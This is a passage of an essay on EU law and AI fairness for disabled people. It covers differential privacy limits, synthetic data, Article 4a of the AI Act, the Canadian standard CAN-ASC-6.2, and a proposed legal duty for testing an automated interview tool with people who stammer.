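Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a result, or a trained model, can depend on any one person. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a particular person's data. A method M is differentially private if, for every possible set of results S,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 1, including someone's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. If ε is 0.1, the limit is about 1.1 times.

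A standard way to publish a count under this rule is to add random noise with a typical size of √2/ε. That typical size is the same for every group, so the noise distorts small counts much more than large ones.

| People in the group | Typical error if ε = 1 | Typical error if ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 3% | 28% |
| 5 | 28% | 283% |

If the interview company accepted the weaker protection, it could use a count of 50 people who stammer, but a count of five would still be unreliable.

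Training a model with differential privacy has a similar drawback. The software usually caps each recording's influence on the model and then adds noise. The cap mainly affects recordings that the model gets badly wrong, because these would otherwise have the most influence. If 990 fluent recordings each have an influence of 1 and ten unusual ones each have an influence of 10, the unusual ones supply 100 of the 1,090 units of total influence, or about 9%. With a cap of 1, they supply only 10 of 1,000, or 1%.

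Privacy and accuracy conflict directly for someone whose speech is unique, because a model could learn to understand her only from her own recordings, and differential privacy limits how much it can learn from one person. The conflict is milder for larger groups because the limit loosens as the group grows. Including the data of g people can make a result up to e^(g × ε) times as likely, which is about 148 times for five people if ε is 1. A model can therefore still learn what hundreds of similar speakers have in common.

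### Can artificial data replace real people?

Synthetic data are artificial records, usually produced by a model trained on real ones. Suppose one of 1,000 real recordings comes from someone with a rare condition, and a model generates 1,000 artificial recordings, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of representing that condition. There is a 37% chance that none of them will represent it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

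The developer could instead generate 500 artificial recordings of speech affected by the condition, but the model would have only one person's speech to work from. The recordings may be close copies of her speech, which could expose her, or they may resemble other speakers so much that they lose what made her speech unusual.

Some synthetic data require no recordings of disabled people. Software can add blocks and repeated sounds to fluent speech, as in the counterfactual test described earlier. This carries little privacy risk and could show that the tool penalises long pauses. But the recordings would contain only the features the developer thought to add, so they might not reveal a fault nobody expected.

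### A difficult result for Article 4a

Under Article 4a, an organisation may use real data about disability to look for bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. This condition is a sensible way to protect large groups, for whom synthetic or anonymised data is more likely to be good enough. Such data is more likely to fail for rare groups, so the condition tends to allow the use of real data about the people who are easiest to identify.

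The requirement that the processing be strictly necessary may prevent some of this. A company needs about 320 people from a group to detect a fall in the group's selection rate from 20% to 14%, as calculated earlier. For a condition that affects 1 in 10,000 applicants, that would take about 3.2 million applications. A company with five such applicants would struggle to argue that it strictly needs their diagnoses for a test that could not detect a fall of that size.

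The company would have a better case for using a few recordings to correct a known fault in transcription, because a small amount of relevant data can help considerably there. The risk to the speakers might be just as high, but the company could cite a likely benefit.

### Reasons to withhold information

Some objections to collecting this data would remain even if it were perfectly secure. The CRPD's principles include individual autonomy and the freedom to make one's own choices (Article 3). Article 22 protects the privacy of disabled people's personal and health information on an equal basis with others. In her Verfassungsblog post, Duell-Piening concludes that disabled people should be able to identify themselves as they choose and to decide whether others may use their data. She adds that disclosure is riskier for some people than for others, a problem she has studied among refugees.

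An applicant who swaps words that are hard to say for easier ones may have decided not to tell the employer that she stammers. If the interview company labels her recording "stammered", it overrides that decision, even if nobody outside the company sees the label. Van Bekkum lists three ways organisations might obtain sensitive data: asking people, running data donation campaigns, and inferring it from other attributes. Inference doesn't require the person's cooperation, so it is the hardest to reconcile with a right to identify oneself.

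The European Disability Forum's *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities* warns that the new rules let developers and users of AI process data about disability without individual consent. This is correct, although the original AI Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to do so. Consent would be a weak safeguard in recruitment, where applicants may be afraid to refuse. Applicants still have their other rights under the GDPR, so they can usually expect to be told about the processing and may be able to object to it.

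Duell-Piening is particularly worried about what she calls coercive data practices, such as an essential service demanding irrelevant personal information from people who have no alternative. In its *Concluding observations* on the EU, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2025) raises a similar concern that people who refuse to let an assistive device collect data may be unable to use some of its vital features. Someone who relies on a device to speak cannot refuse as freely as someone choosing a phone game.

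The committee that monitors the CRPD recommended that the EU keep assistive technology available to people whether or not they agree to share their data. It also wanted collection limited to what is necessary and an easy way to opt out. It noted that some people with intellectual or psychosocial disabilities may be unable to give or refuse consent themselves if the law lets someone else make decisions for them.

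A duty to have representative data could put new pressure on people to disclose a disability. For example, a provider with too few recordings of stammered speech might make every user answer a question about disability before using its service. Duell-Piening finds this ironic because the AI Act's drafters wanted to protect people's autonomy when they interact with AI, but the search for data could reduce that autonomy before the system exists. This is mainly a prediction for now, since the Act's data duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

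Article 4(3) of the CRPD also gives disabled people a collective say, by requiring states to consult them closely and involve them actively in decisions that concern them. In Duell-Piening's view, these include decisions about how the law lets organisations categorise and use disability data. In March 2025 the UN committee found that the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states meet, lacked a mechanism for such consultation. EDRi complains that the European Commission then prepared the AI Omnibus largely through "reality check" discussions with industry, without a robust impact assessment or public consultation.

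The CRPD is of limited use to anyone who wants to challenge the result in court. The committee was concerned that the convention's rights have no direct effect in EU law and that courts cannot directly use it to assess the validity of EU legislation. A disabled person who objected to Article 4a would probably need to rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights instead.

### The duty to collect disability data

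The CRPD treats data collection partly as a threat, but Article 31 also obliges states to collect information, including statistics, that helps them carry out the convention. They must protect people's privacy when they do so, and break the information down where appropriate.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities urged the EU to collect more data about disabled people. It welcomed Eurostat's disability database but criticised the lack of figures by type of disability and the omission of people in institutions. It recommended wider use of the Washington Group's short set of questions, along with information about barriers and possible support. It also wanted figures broken down by gender, age, race, ethnicity, standard of living and LGBTIQ+ identity.

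Combining all these details would quickly make people identifiable. Suppose a statistical office uses six types of difficulty, two sexes, four age bands, four ethnic groups, three income bands and a yes-or-no question on LGBTIQ+ identity. That gives 6 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,152 combinations. If 970 people in a survey of 10,000 have a lot of difficulty and are sorted by their main difficulty, there will be fewer than one person per combination on average. The office can largely avoid the problem by publishing separate tables for age, income and so on, and the committee did not ask for every detail in a single table.

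This option is less useful to an AI developer than to a government, which can plan services using totals. A developer training a speech recognition model needs individual recordings. Article 31 also places its duty on states, for public purposes, so it does not oblige a software company to gather health data. A company could still use public figures to see which groups its own data might be missing.

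The committee was concerned that the AI Act allows AI to make decisions in education despite the risk of discrimination. It asked the EU to ensure that these systems do not discriminate against disabled people, but it said little about how to make AI fair and did not say whether developers should collect more data. It adopted its recommendations eight months before the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, so it was not commenting on Article 4a.

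A strong argument against refusing to collect the data is that any discrimination becomes harder to find, even though people's privacy is safer. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions could not test its Universal Credit model for disability bias because too few claimants had answered its equality questions. The EU's data protection authorities accept this argument in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). Using sensitive data to look for bias creates risks for the people in the data, but failing to correct bias may put many more people at risk once the system is in use.

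This argument is more persuasive for some groups than for others. Of 100,000 applicants, about 1,000 would stammer but only ten would have a condition that affects 1 in 10,000. Correcting a fault that affects people who stammer could therefore help a hundred times as many applicants, and the people who supplied the recordings would be harder to identify. Faults that affect the smaller group still matter, but it may be better to find them in another way.

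Van Bekkum notes that an audit can sometimes be done without sensitive data. In the Dutch student grants case, the auditors had no data on ethnicity, so they tested for bias against groups that the law does not specifically protect. Such a test can give a first impression, but it cannot show how a system treats a particular ethnic group. Similarly, the interview company could compare answers with long and short pauses without asking anyone about a stammer, although some people pause just to think.

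### What did rights bodies ask for?

The joint opinion came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. Both bodies supported the wider permission in principle but wanted tighter limits. The Commission had proposed replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary" for high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for others.

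Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, took a similar view in a joint statement in March 2026. The statement is part of *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026), a message to the Dutch Senate from the Dutch human rights institute, College voor de Rechten van de Mens.

Duell-Piening quotes the statement's warning that the change could legitimise "a substantial increase in the scale and scope" of sensitive data collection. The quotation is accurate, but in the same section the two networks "generally endorse" the wider permission. They objected to weak safeguards in the Commission's proposal, which legislators later tightened.

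They also distinguished between collecting sensitive data to audit a system and collecting it in advance to develop one. An auditor might recruit 100 people who stammer, test the finished interview tool and delete the recordings. A developer might label every speaker in its training data in case a bias turned up later. Equinet and ENNHRI thought both could be legitimate, but wanted the use of sensitive data tied to concrete duties to prevent discrimination.

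The table compares the main requests with the European Union's final text and the full wording of the new article in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*.

| Request | Made by | Did the final text meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Require strict necessity | Both | Yes, for every organisation that uses the permission |
| Remove the words "as appropriate", which made the safeguards vague | Equinet and ENNHRI | Yes, all the conditions must be met |
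| Make clear whether organisations outside the high-risk rules have a duty to look for bias | EDPB and EDPS | Yes, Article 4a creates no such duty |
| Outside high-risk systems, allow sensitive data only where the possible harm is serious enough | EDPB and EDPS | Partly, the bias must be likely to affect safety or rights or cause unlawful discrimination, but there is no separate test of seriousness |
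| Give examples of systems outside the high-risk category | EDPB and EDPS | Partly, a recital gives one, on permits and licences |
| Tie the use of sensitive data to duties against discrimination | Equinet and ENNHRI | Only for providers of high-risk systems |
| Let equality bodies request documents directly under the AI Act | Equinet and ENNHRI | No, they must go through the market surveillance authority |

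The data protection authorities therefore got much of what they wanted on sensitive data. The European Disability Forum and EDRi still opposed the Omnibus after the legislators reached a deal in May. The Forum believes it significantly widens access to highly sensitive data, and EDRi urged members of the European Parliament to reject the whole law.

EDRi's most practical objection is that regulators may find it harder to notice misuse when AI falls outside the high-risk category. Developers of such AI may now use health data to look for bias, but most of the AI Act's other duties do not apply to them. The EDPB and EDPS point out that the GDPR still applies in full and that data protection authorities can supervise this work. The authorities do have these powers, but they may never find out about a company that quietly labels its users' voices.

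### Will the definition of personal data change?

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed a separate bill, the Digital Omnibus, that would change the GDPR's definition of personal data. Equinet and ENNHRI explain that information might then not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person, even if another organisation could.

Suppose the interview company sends a laboratory coded recordings of people with a rare condition but keeps the list of names. The laboratory might argue that the recordings are not personal data in its hands, so neither the GDPR nor Article 4a's conditions apply to it. But if it later shared the recordings with someone from a speaker's town, that person might recognise her.

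The member states' governments do not support this change. They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) also reports that the definition would stay the same. The bill is not yet law, because the Council still has to negotiate the final text. On 17 November, the topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned.

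Other parts of the bill could matter as much for disabled people. The privacy group noyb says in *AI* (2026) that the governments' position creates "massive loopholes for AI". In June, EDRi warned that the bill would let developers keep sensitive data in AI datasets if removing it was impossible or disproportionately difficult. Almost any large collection of speech includes people who stammer. Removing their recordings would protect their privacy, but a model trained on the remaining recordings would probably recognise their speech less accurately.

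## What would a cautious legal duty require?

The interview company could satisfy a simple duty to use representative data by recording more disabled people, even if the recordings didn't make its tool fairer. A cautious duty would require the company to explain what the recordings could achieve before making them. It would also protect applicants whom no dataset is likely to represent well. A legal scholar, a computer scientist, a European disability organisation and a Canadian standards body have each proposed parts of such a duty, but they disagree about how much data to collect.

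### Scholars and campaigners

In her Verfassungsblog post, Duell-Piening calls for closer scrutiny of the claimed need for disability data, a free choice about disclosure, and a say for disabled people in the rules. She also argues that treating representative data as the cure for bias gives organisations no incentive to change anything else. She does not draft a rule, and she leaves the technical solutions to engineers.

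She points to an alternative from Mike Wald, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton. In *AI Data-Driven Personalisation and Disability Inclusion*, Wald (2021) argues that classification needs large amounts of data about groups and works poorly for people as varied as disabled people. He would rather fit a system to each person and design it for unusual cases from the start.

A system can be personalised without training a model on the user's voice, a process that can be hard work for the speaker. Wald gives the example of a phone that reads text aloud at five possible speeds. Comparing every pair of speeds to find the one a user prefers would take ten comparisons, but a method that uses each answer to choose the next pair needs at most three. The interview company could similarly let applicants choose a longer time limit or hide the countdown clock without needing any training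 data. Such choices can still reveal a disability. Wald notes that someone who has a screen reader turned on is very probably blind or partially sighted.

Wald thinks inclusive datasets would be better than statistical techniques that give a small group more weight, as long as developers respect ethics, privacy and safety. He therefore sees less need to choose between collecting data and personalisation than Duell-Piening's post might suggest.

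The European Disability Forum's *Position Paper on the European Commission Proposal for Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) calls for "disability representation in datasets" and the involvement of disabled people's organisations. The Forum also wanted the EU to ban AI systems that determine access to jobs, education and essential services. Legislators instead allowed most of these systems and classed them as high-risk.

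The Forum still has both concerns. Its AI policy officer, Noori (2025), urges members to push for thorough bias testing, but also warns that some uses of AI are wrong even when the system assesses a disabled person accurately.

### The Canadian standard

Accessibility Standards Canada's national standard CAN-ASC-6.2, *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), is much more detailed. Jutta Treviranus, who reported that vehicle models failed to recognise her friend's backward-moving wheelchair, chaired the committee that wrote it, and Noori was a member. The standard is voluntary, and the federal body that publishes it cannot enforce it.

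Clause 11.1.1 requires organisations to ensure that training data neither under-represent nor misrepresent disabled people. Organisations must avoid biased labels, biased proxies and synthetic data that fail to reflect the variety of disabled people's experience. Clause 12.4 also requires them to involve relevant disabled people in judging whether each dataset suits each task.

The same dataset can be acceptable or unacceptable depending on what happens to the people it represents badly. An annex illustrates this with face recognition data from 100,000 people, more than 90% of them not disabled, recorded in controlled laboratory conditions. The data would be appropriate for helping flight attendants check passport photos, if a person could identify a passenger in real time without any delay or worse service for disabled people. They would be inappropriate for a system that controlled the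 entrance to a building and gave people no way to bypass it.

The committee defined "statistical discrimination" as the harm that statistical reasoning does to people who are far from the average, and specified that proportional representation cannot eliminate it. Clause 11.2.6 therefore requires organisations to obtain disabled people's informed consent and give them access to an equivalent alternative before subjecting them to AI-assisted decisions.

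Clause 11.1.2 requires systems to perform comparably for disabled people and others, and clause 11.1.3 requires organisations to report separate results for disabled people. Clauses 12.5.2 and 12.6.3 require organisations to engage disabled people or their organisations before a system is used, and to pay them fairly. This paid work covers accessibility testing and, when an organisation buys a system, an impact assessment. It does not expressly include checking whether a score is accurate.

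The standard also covers small disadvantages that add up to serious harm. Suppose ten employers each use a tool that gives most applicants a 20% chance of progressing but gives an applicant who stammers a 16% chance. Each tool just meets the four-fifths rule. If the ten results are independent, the chance that all ten employers reject her is 17% (0.84¹⁰), compared with 11% for other applicants (0.8¹⁰). If the employers all use the same tool, the results are unlikely to be independent, and one fault could lead all ten to reject her.

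Under Clause 11.2.2, organisations are not to use a lack of "quantifiable certainty" as a reason to postpone protection against serious or irreversible harm. This rule is especially important for groups too small to produce a statistically significant result.

The strongest part of the standard is its requirement for alternatives to AI. Clause 12.11 requires organisations to offer disabled people a decision made by a human with relevant expertise, or a process in which a human supervises the AI or makes the final decision. The alternative must be equivalent in availability, cost and convenience, and reasonably quick. For example, a blind student could refuse exam software that monitors eye movements and ask for a human supervisor, without penalty.

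Three clauses would be hard to apply as written:

- A company could report one result for all disabled people under clause 11.1.3 and miss a group that its tool excludes.
- Clause 12.14.2 requires anonymisation strong enough to make re-identification impossible, which a company could rarely guarantee for recordings of an unusual voice.
- Clause 11.2.6 requires consent from disabled people in particular, but an employer does not know which applicants are disabled.

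Clause 11.4.3 helps with the last problem by making an alternative available to all clients, employees and other affected people. An employer that offers everyone the alternative does not have to ask who is disabled.

### Where the proposals conflict

The European Disability Forum and Accessibility Standards Canada want disabled people to be included in the data, while Duell-Piening wants them to be free to stay out. A company can respect both aims if enough people volunteer, but not if, for example, only ten people in a region have a condition and all of them decline.

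The company then has an uncorrected gap in its data. A cautious law would limit what the company could do with the tool, so that nobody had to give up their privacy to get a fair assessment. Requiring representative data would put pressure on the ten people to take part, and merely excusing the gap would let the company use an untested tool on them.

The proposals also differ on whether to allow some systems. The Forum's ban would have removed the interview tool from recruitment, while Canada's standard would allow it with safeguards. The duty below follows Canada because EU law already permits such tools. The duty does not settle whether scoring people's interviews is a good idea.

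### Before collecting data

The duty would have eight parts. First, a provider would have to make a reasoned case before it collected disability data, as Duell-Piening's argument implies. It would identify the fault, explain why data could correct it, estimate how much data it needed and set a measure of success. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* makes the related point that permission to use sensitive data does not make a non-discriminatory system possible.

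The case for collecting data would be fairly easy to make for transcription, where modest amounts of relevant speech have reduced errors considerably, but much harder for a score based on managers' past decisions. The requirement should also apply to refusals to collect data, because a provider may save money by overlooking a fault that data could correct. No source proposes a rule covering both collection and refusal, but it follows from the difference between the evidence on recognition and the evidence on decisions.

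The provider would also keep a public record of the people its system does not adequately cover. Accessibility Standards Canada already requires organisations to publish information about a system's potential risks before deploying it. The list of groups not covered is an inference from that rule and clause 12.4. An entry might read, "tested on timed answers in English from 60 people who stammer; not tested with deaf speakers". To protect privacy, the record should not reveal that a single person with a rare condition took part.

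Any disability data would be voluntary and self-described. The Royal Society's *Disability technology report* recommends collecting data about specific functional challenges instead of focusing on identity. The interview company could ask volunteers whether time limits, reading questions on a screen or looking at a camera affected how they answered, and leave space for anything it had not anticipated. It would not need to ask for a diagnosis, though the answers could still be health data. Volunteers might also differ from people who declined, so the company could not use the answers to estimate how common a difficulty was.

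People who object to the collection of their data should still be able to use the service, as the European Disability Forum said in 2021. Accessibility Standards Canada also says that people should be able to withdraw consent at any time without negative consequences. A provider could stop using a withdrawn recording in future tests, but removing its influence from a trained model would be harder. The provider should explain this before anyone agrees to take part.

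### Testing the system

A provider would have to look separately at the groups its task was likely to affect, and use other evidence for groups too small to compare. Passing a test that pools these groups would not be enough. This rule is an inference from the statistics of small groups, since even Canada's standard does not expressly require results by type of impairment.

Some of these tests need no personal data. Noori describes a 2021 study by Venkit and Wilson of software that rates how negative a text is. The sentence "My neighbour is a blind person" scored −0.50, while a version with the more offensive term "mentally handicapped" scored −0.10. If a website deleted everything below −0.30, it would delete the first sentence and keep the second. The average of the two scores is −0.30, so a pooled result would not show that the filter was removing what people wrote about blindness.

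The duty would require paid testing with disabled people. The fair pay requirement comes from Canada's standard, but the duty would extend it beyond accessibility testing to tests of the accuracy and effects of a system's outputs. Testing only for accessibility could miss cases where a person finds an interview platform easy to use but receives an absurd score.

A small panel can find faults much more easily than it can prove that there are none. Suppose *n* people test the tool and none of them experiences a serious error. With 95% confidence, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as

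1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Testers with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The formula is meant for a random sample of testers, which volunteers rarely are, so the real uncertainty is greater. Still, one serious error among five testers can be enough reason to change a tool, although five successes are very weak evidence that it is safe.

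### When the system is in use

Applicants would be able to request accommodation or human assessment without disclosing a disability to the model. Accessibility Standards Canada and the European Disability Forum both support alternatives for people who object. The requirement to keep the request from the model is inferred from the conflict between discrimination law and data protection law. An applicant could tell a recruiter that she needed more time, or choose a human interview from a list open to everyone, without the software receiving data that marked her as disabled.

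Organisations would also have to monitor complaints. Clause 12.12 of the Canadian standard requires a timetable for responses, a way to contest decisions anonymously and a chance to appeal against the proposed remedy. Clause 12.8.2 requires a public registry of harms, contested decisions and reported barriers. The European Disability Forum wanted EU law to allow collective complaints, so that people would not have to challenge a company alone.

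Finally, an organisation would have to limit its use of a system if it could not show that the system was safe for a group. Under clause 12.13.3, organisations must halt a system that has deteriorated and no longer meets the criteria for disabled people. The cautious duty would also cover a system that may never have met those criteria. If a provider's only evidence came from five testers with a rare speech condition, no employer could reject someone with that condition based on the system's score.

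The employer might not know who had the condition, so the limit would have to work without that information. A person could, for example, listen to every recording that the software transcribed with low confidence. Background noise and unfamiliar accents would also trigger this check, so it would not single out disabled people. It would miss recordings that the software transcribed wrongly but with high confidence, so applicants would also need to be able to ask for a human.

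### How much of this does EU law already require?

The table gives the source of each part of the duty and the place it could have in EU law.

| Part of the duty | Main source | What is inferred | Possible legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned case for data | Duell-Piening | Reasons are needed for not collecting data too | Articles 4a and 10, with details in standards |
| Public record of people not covered | Accessibility Standards Canada | The list of groups | Article 10 for the record; new law for publication |
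| No compliance by pooled test alone | Statistics of small groups | The whole rule | Article 9, with details in standards |
| Paid testing | Accessibility Standards Canada | Testing of scores as well as accessibility | Testing methods in standards; new law to guarantee pay |
| Voluntary, self-described data | Duell-Piening and the Royal Society | The form of the questions | Partly data protection law; new law for a general right to refuse |
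| Human route without disclosure to the model | Accessibility Standards Canada and the European Disability Forum | Separation of requests from the model | Partly accommodation law and Articles 14 and 26; new law for a right open to all |
| Monitoring of complaints | Accessibility Standards Canada and the European Disability Forum | None | Articles 9, 26 and 27; new law for a public registry |
| Limits on unsafe use | Accessibility Standards Canada | The limit applies before any harm occurs | Articles 9 and 26; new law for an automatic limit |

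Article 10(2)(d), on assumptions, and Article 10(2)(h), on data gaps, can support a written record of why a provider needs data and whom its data do not cover. Article 10(2)(e) also helps, because the European Commission's text requires an assessment of the availability, quantity and suitability of the data sets that the provider needs. A provider that listed stammered speech as a gap without considering whether suitable recordings existed would not have completed that assessment.

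The reasons that a provider must record under Article 4a would supply part of the reasoned case, but the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu does not require the provider to set a measure of success in advance. The recording duty also covers only data processed under the article's permission, so it would probably not apply to recordings that volunteers supplied under the GDPR's separate rules on consent.

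Article 9 may be the best basis for rejecting pooled tests. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the remaining risk from "each hazard", as well as the overall risk, to be acceptable. If the tool cannot transcribe people who stammer, that is arguably a hazard of its own, and good results for wheelchair users do not reduce it. Providers must also test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, which should stop them from choosing a convenient pass mark afterwards.

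Article 9 leaves the choice of threshold largely to the provider. It also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A provider cannot stop an employer from refusing someone more time, but it can offer a setting that allows more time and tell employers when to use it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and, where appropriate, override their output. Article 26 requires the employer to give this task to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article gives an applicant a right to ask that person to listen to her recording.

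Article 26(5) comes closer to a limit on unsafe use. If an employer has reason to think that a system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the system and inform the regulator and the provider or distributor. Several complaints from people who stammer could provide such a reason. However, employers may be reluctant to conclude that the tool presents a risk, because they would then have to stop using it for everyone. A narrower rule that required them to stop using it only for the affected people might be easier to follow.

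Most private employers are exempt from Article 27, but a city council that used the interview tool would not be. The European Commission's *Article 27* would require the council to identify the groups the tool was likely to affect, the specific risks to them and the arrangements for complaints, and to send the results to the regulator.

EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that the amended law lets organisations cross-refer to their data protection assessments, which could narrow the exercise to privacy risks. The council might then conclude that it stored its recordings safely without checking whether the score was fair.

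Harmonised standards could supply much of the missing detail for providers. The draft standards on datasets and bias could specify what a reasoned case should contain, when a provider should report results separately for each group, and what it should do when a group is too small to test. They could not settle the employer's duties in Article 26, because the presumption of compliance they give covers only the technical requirements for high-risk systems.

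Guidelines could help employers. The Commission's Omnibus proposal, as published by the Council of the European Union, listed guidelines in preparation on the duties of providers and deployers, along with a template for fundamental rights assessments. The template could include a question about how someone can get a human assessment without revealing a diagnosis, but guidelines cannot create a right to a human assessment.

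The EU would need new law to create a right to a human route, a public registry and an automatic limit on untested uses. Member states might be able to act sooner in employment. Article 2(11) of the Act (included in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) lets them adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. It is less clear whether a job applicant counts as a worker for this purpose.

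### The interview tool under this duty

The company would first write down its assumptions and stop scoring pace, which it can do without disability data. It would then argue for improving transcription by citing the results for other speech impairments and explaining why they might apply to stammering.

Suppose a company pays 60 people who stammer to record unscripted answers under realistic time limits. Before the test, it defines a serious error as a wrong transcript that changes the outcome of the interview, and sets a maximum rate of 5%. A person prepares a correct transcript of each answer, and the company scores both that and the automatic transcript. The outcome changes for three of the 60 speakers, or 5%.

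The observed rate is exactly 5%, but with 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 12%, so the company has not shown that the tool meets its limit. The company should add relevant recordings to the training data and test again on new speakers. Until the tool passes, the company's public record should state that the tool is unsafe as a basis for rejecting people who stammer, and its contract should forbid employers from using it that way.

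Comparing transcripts would not detect unfair scores for accurately transcribed answers. To find those, the company could ask people who know the job to assess the answers without seeing the tool's scores. If the assessors valued an answer that the tool marked down, the company would have to find out why.

The employer would need to check the record before buying the tool. Canada's standard suggests that a neutral expert should also verify that the system meets the accessibility and equity criteria, and that the contract should let the employer end the deal if the system later fails to meet them. The employer would then tell every applicant about the tool in advance and offer three choices on the same page: a standard recording, a recording with no time limit, or an interview with a person. It would not ask applicants to explain their choice.

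The interview with a person would have to take place before the employer filled the vacancy. If it took three weeks longer than the automated version, it would not be equivalent. The employer would also have to stop recruiters from treating the choice of a person as a sign of disability or lack of confidence. Offering the option to everyone helps, but if only disabled applicants chose it, recruiters might soon guess the reason.

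When someone complained, the employer would record the feature involved, such as the time limit or transcript, without having to record a diagnosis. It would then send the provider the number of complaints about each feature. One employer might receive a single complaint about transcription, but a provider with 200 customers might learn of 40 and be able to identify a common fault.

Once the relevant duties in existing law apply, the employer must tell the applicant that it is using a high-risk system to help make the decision (Article 26(11)). It must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months, which may preserve evidence for a regulator. Noori notes that Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation when such a decision affects them legally or could affect their health, safety or fundamental rights. The applicant could separately request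 an accommodation.

The cautious duty would also give her the right to choose a human assessment without giving a reason, to see whether the provider had tested the tool with people who stammer, and to appeal to someone who could change the result. A qualified person would have to judge what she said without relying on a transcript known to be unreliable, but the duty would not entitle her to the job or to a favourable score.

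### Would the duty excuse companies from measuring bias?

A company might welcome a rule that let it question the need for disability data. It could declare that the data would not help, list a dozen groups as "not covered" and carry on. Noori's call for thorough testing reflects a reasonable fear that problems will stay hidden if nobody looks for them.

The duty would make it expensive to list a group as not covered instead of collecting data from it. A company that did this to people who stammer would have to provide a human alternative for them, and it could not sell the tool as suitable for rejecting them. It would also have to explain why it had not collected recordings when a small amount of data was likely to help. The regulator could compare this explanation with the public records of competitors that had collected such recordings.

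Some companies would still rather pay for human interviews than improve a tool, which could leave disabled people with a separate service and little benefit from progress in speech recognition. Canada's requirement that systems perform comparably for disabled people helps counter this risk, and regulators should treat "not covered" as temporary wherever better data is realistically available.

### Could anyone enforce it?

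Words such as "reasoned", "fair" and "equivalent" leave room for argument. Accessibility Standards Canada accepts this because, it explains, precise technical requirements would not address the diversity of disabled people or keep up with changes in AI. It therefore focuses on processes and intended outcomes, and expects more precise guidance to follow.

Much of the duty would be easy to check. A regulator can find out whether a company set its threshold before a test, whether it paid its testers, and whether applicants who chose a human over the tool waited longer. A missing record would be a breach even if the regulator could not prove that the tool was biased. Judging the quality of the company's reasoning would be harder, but courts regularly make a similarly hard judgment when they decide whether an accommodation is reasonable.

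Enforcement is a bigger problem, because a duty that relied on individuals to sue would probably have the same weak enforcement that Binns and Kirkham criticise in equality law. Regulators would need to inspect records without waiting for a complaint, and disability organisations would need to be able to complain on behalf of a group.

### What would it cost small firms?

Testing costs would burden small providers most. If 60 testers each spend two hours on a test at €50 an hour, their pay comes to €6,000. Testing six groups of that size would cost €36,000, excluding staff time and analysis. A provider with 200 customers could recover this by charging each one €180, but a provider with five customers would have to charge each one €7,200.

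The figures are invented, but they suggest that small providers should be able to share a panel of testers. An independent body could recruit the testers, obtain their consent to a series of tests and send each provider only its own results. A shared panel would also spare people with rare conditions from giving the same recordings to several companies. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* lists relief for small "mid-cap" enterprises among the Omnibus's reforms. Lawmakers could similarly reduce paperwork for small providers without exempting them from the limits on unsafe use, since an applicant suffers the same harm whatever the size of the company.

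Employers' costs would depend on how many applicants chose a human interviewer. If 5% of 2,000 applicants did, and each interview took 20 minutes, the employer would need about 33 hours of interviewing. At the same rate, a small employer with 40 applicants would need 40 minutes. Some changes, such as removing an unnecessary time limit, would cost very little.

### Why have a special rule for disability?

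Most of the duty would work equally well for other people who may be rare in a dataset, such as speakers of a minority language, members of a small ethnic group and people with an unusual career history. Pooled tests can hide harm to any small group, and a human alternative to the software, open to everyone, would help a fluent speaker whose regional accent the software could not recognise.

This is a good reason to write those parts generally. The parts on accommodation are different, because the law rarely requires accommodation for other characteristics. Wald also argues that disability is so varied that it needs its own solutions. A general duty covering small groups, with additional rules on disability, would fit both points better than a law that covered only disability.

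### How can consultation be more than a formality?

A company could invite one disabled person to a meeting, ignore her advice and then claim to have consulted the disabled community. Even a sincere company might wrongly assume that a few articulate volunteers speak for people with very different impairments.

Lawmakers can also fail to consult the people affected. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* shares EDRi's objection to the lack of public consultation on the Omnibus. A duty that promised disabled people influence over companies would look weak if the EU had denied them a say in drafting it.

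Canada offers a better model for writing the rules. At least 30% of the experts on Accessibility Standards Canada's technical committees must be disabled people, and the body pays disabled people to encourage them to take part. Its *Canada releases world’s first standard on accessible and equitable AI* says that the committee behind CAN-ASC-6.2 consisted mainly of disabled people and members of other "equity-deserving groups", and reports a full public review. Committee membership does not guarantee influence, but it is harder for a committee to ignore a large minority of its members than a single adviser.

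Within companies, the most useful safeguard would be to connect advice to decisions. Clause 12.8.3 of the Canadian standard requires organisations to work with national disability organisations and other experts to set thresholds for unacceptable harm. Under the cautious duty, a provider would also publish the main advice it received, if the advisers agreed, and explain any decision to reject it. If the testers had found that a time limit made people stammer more, the provider would have to change the limit or defend it in public.
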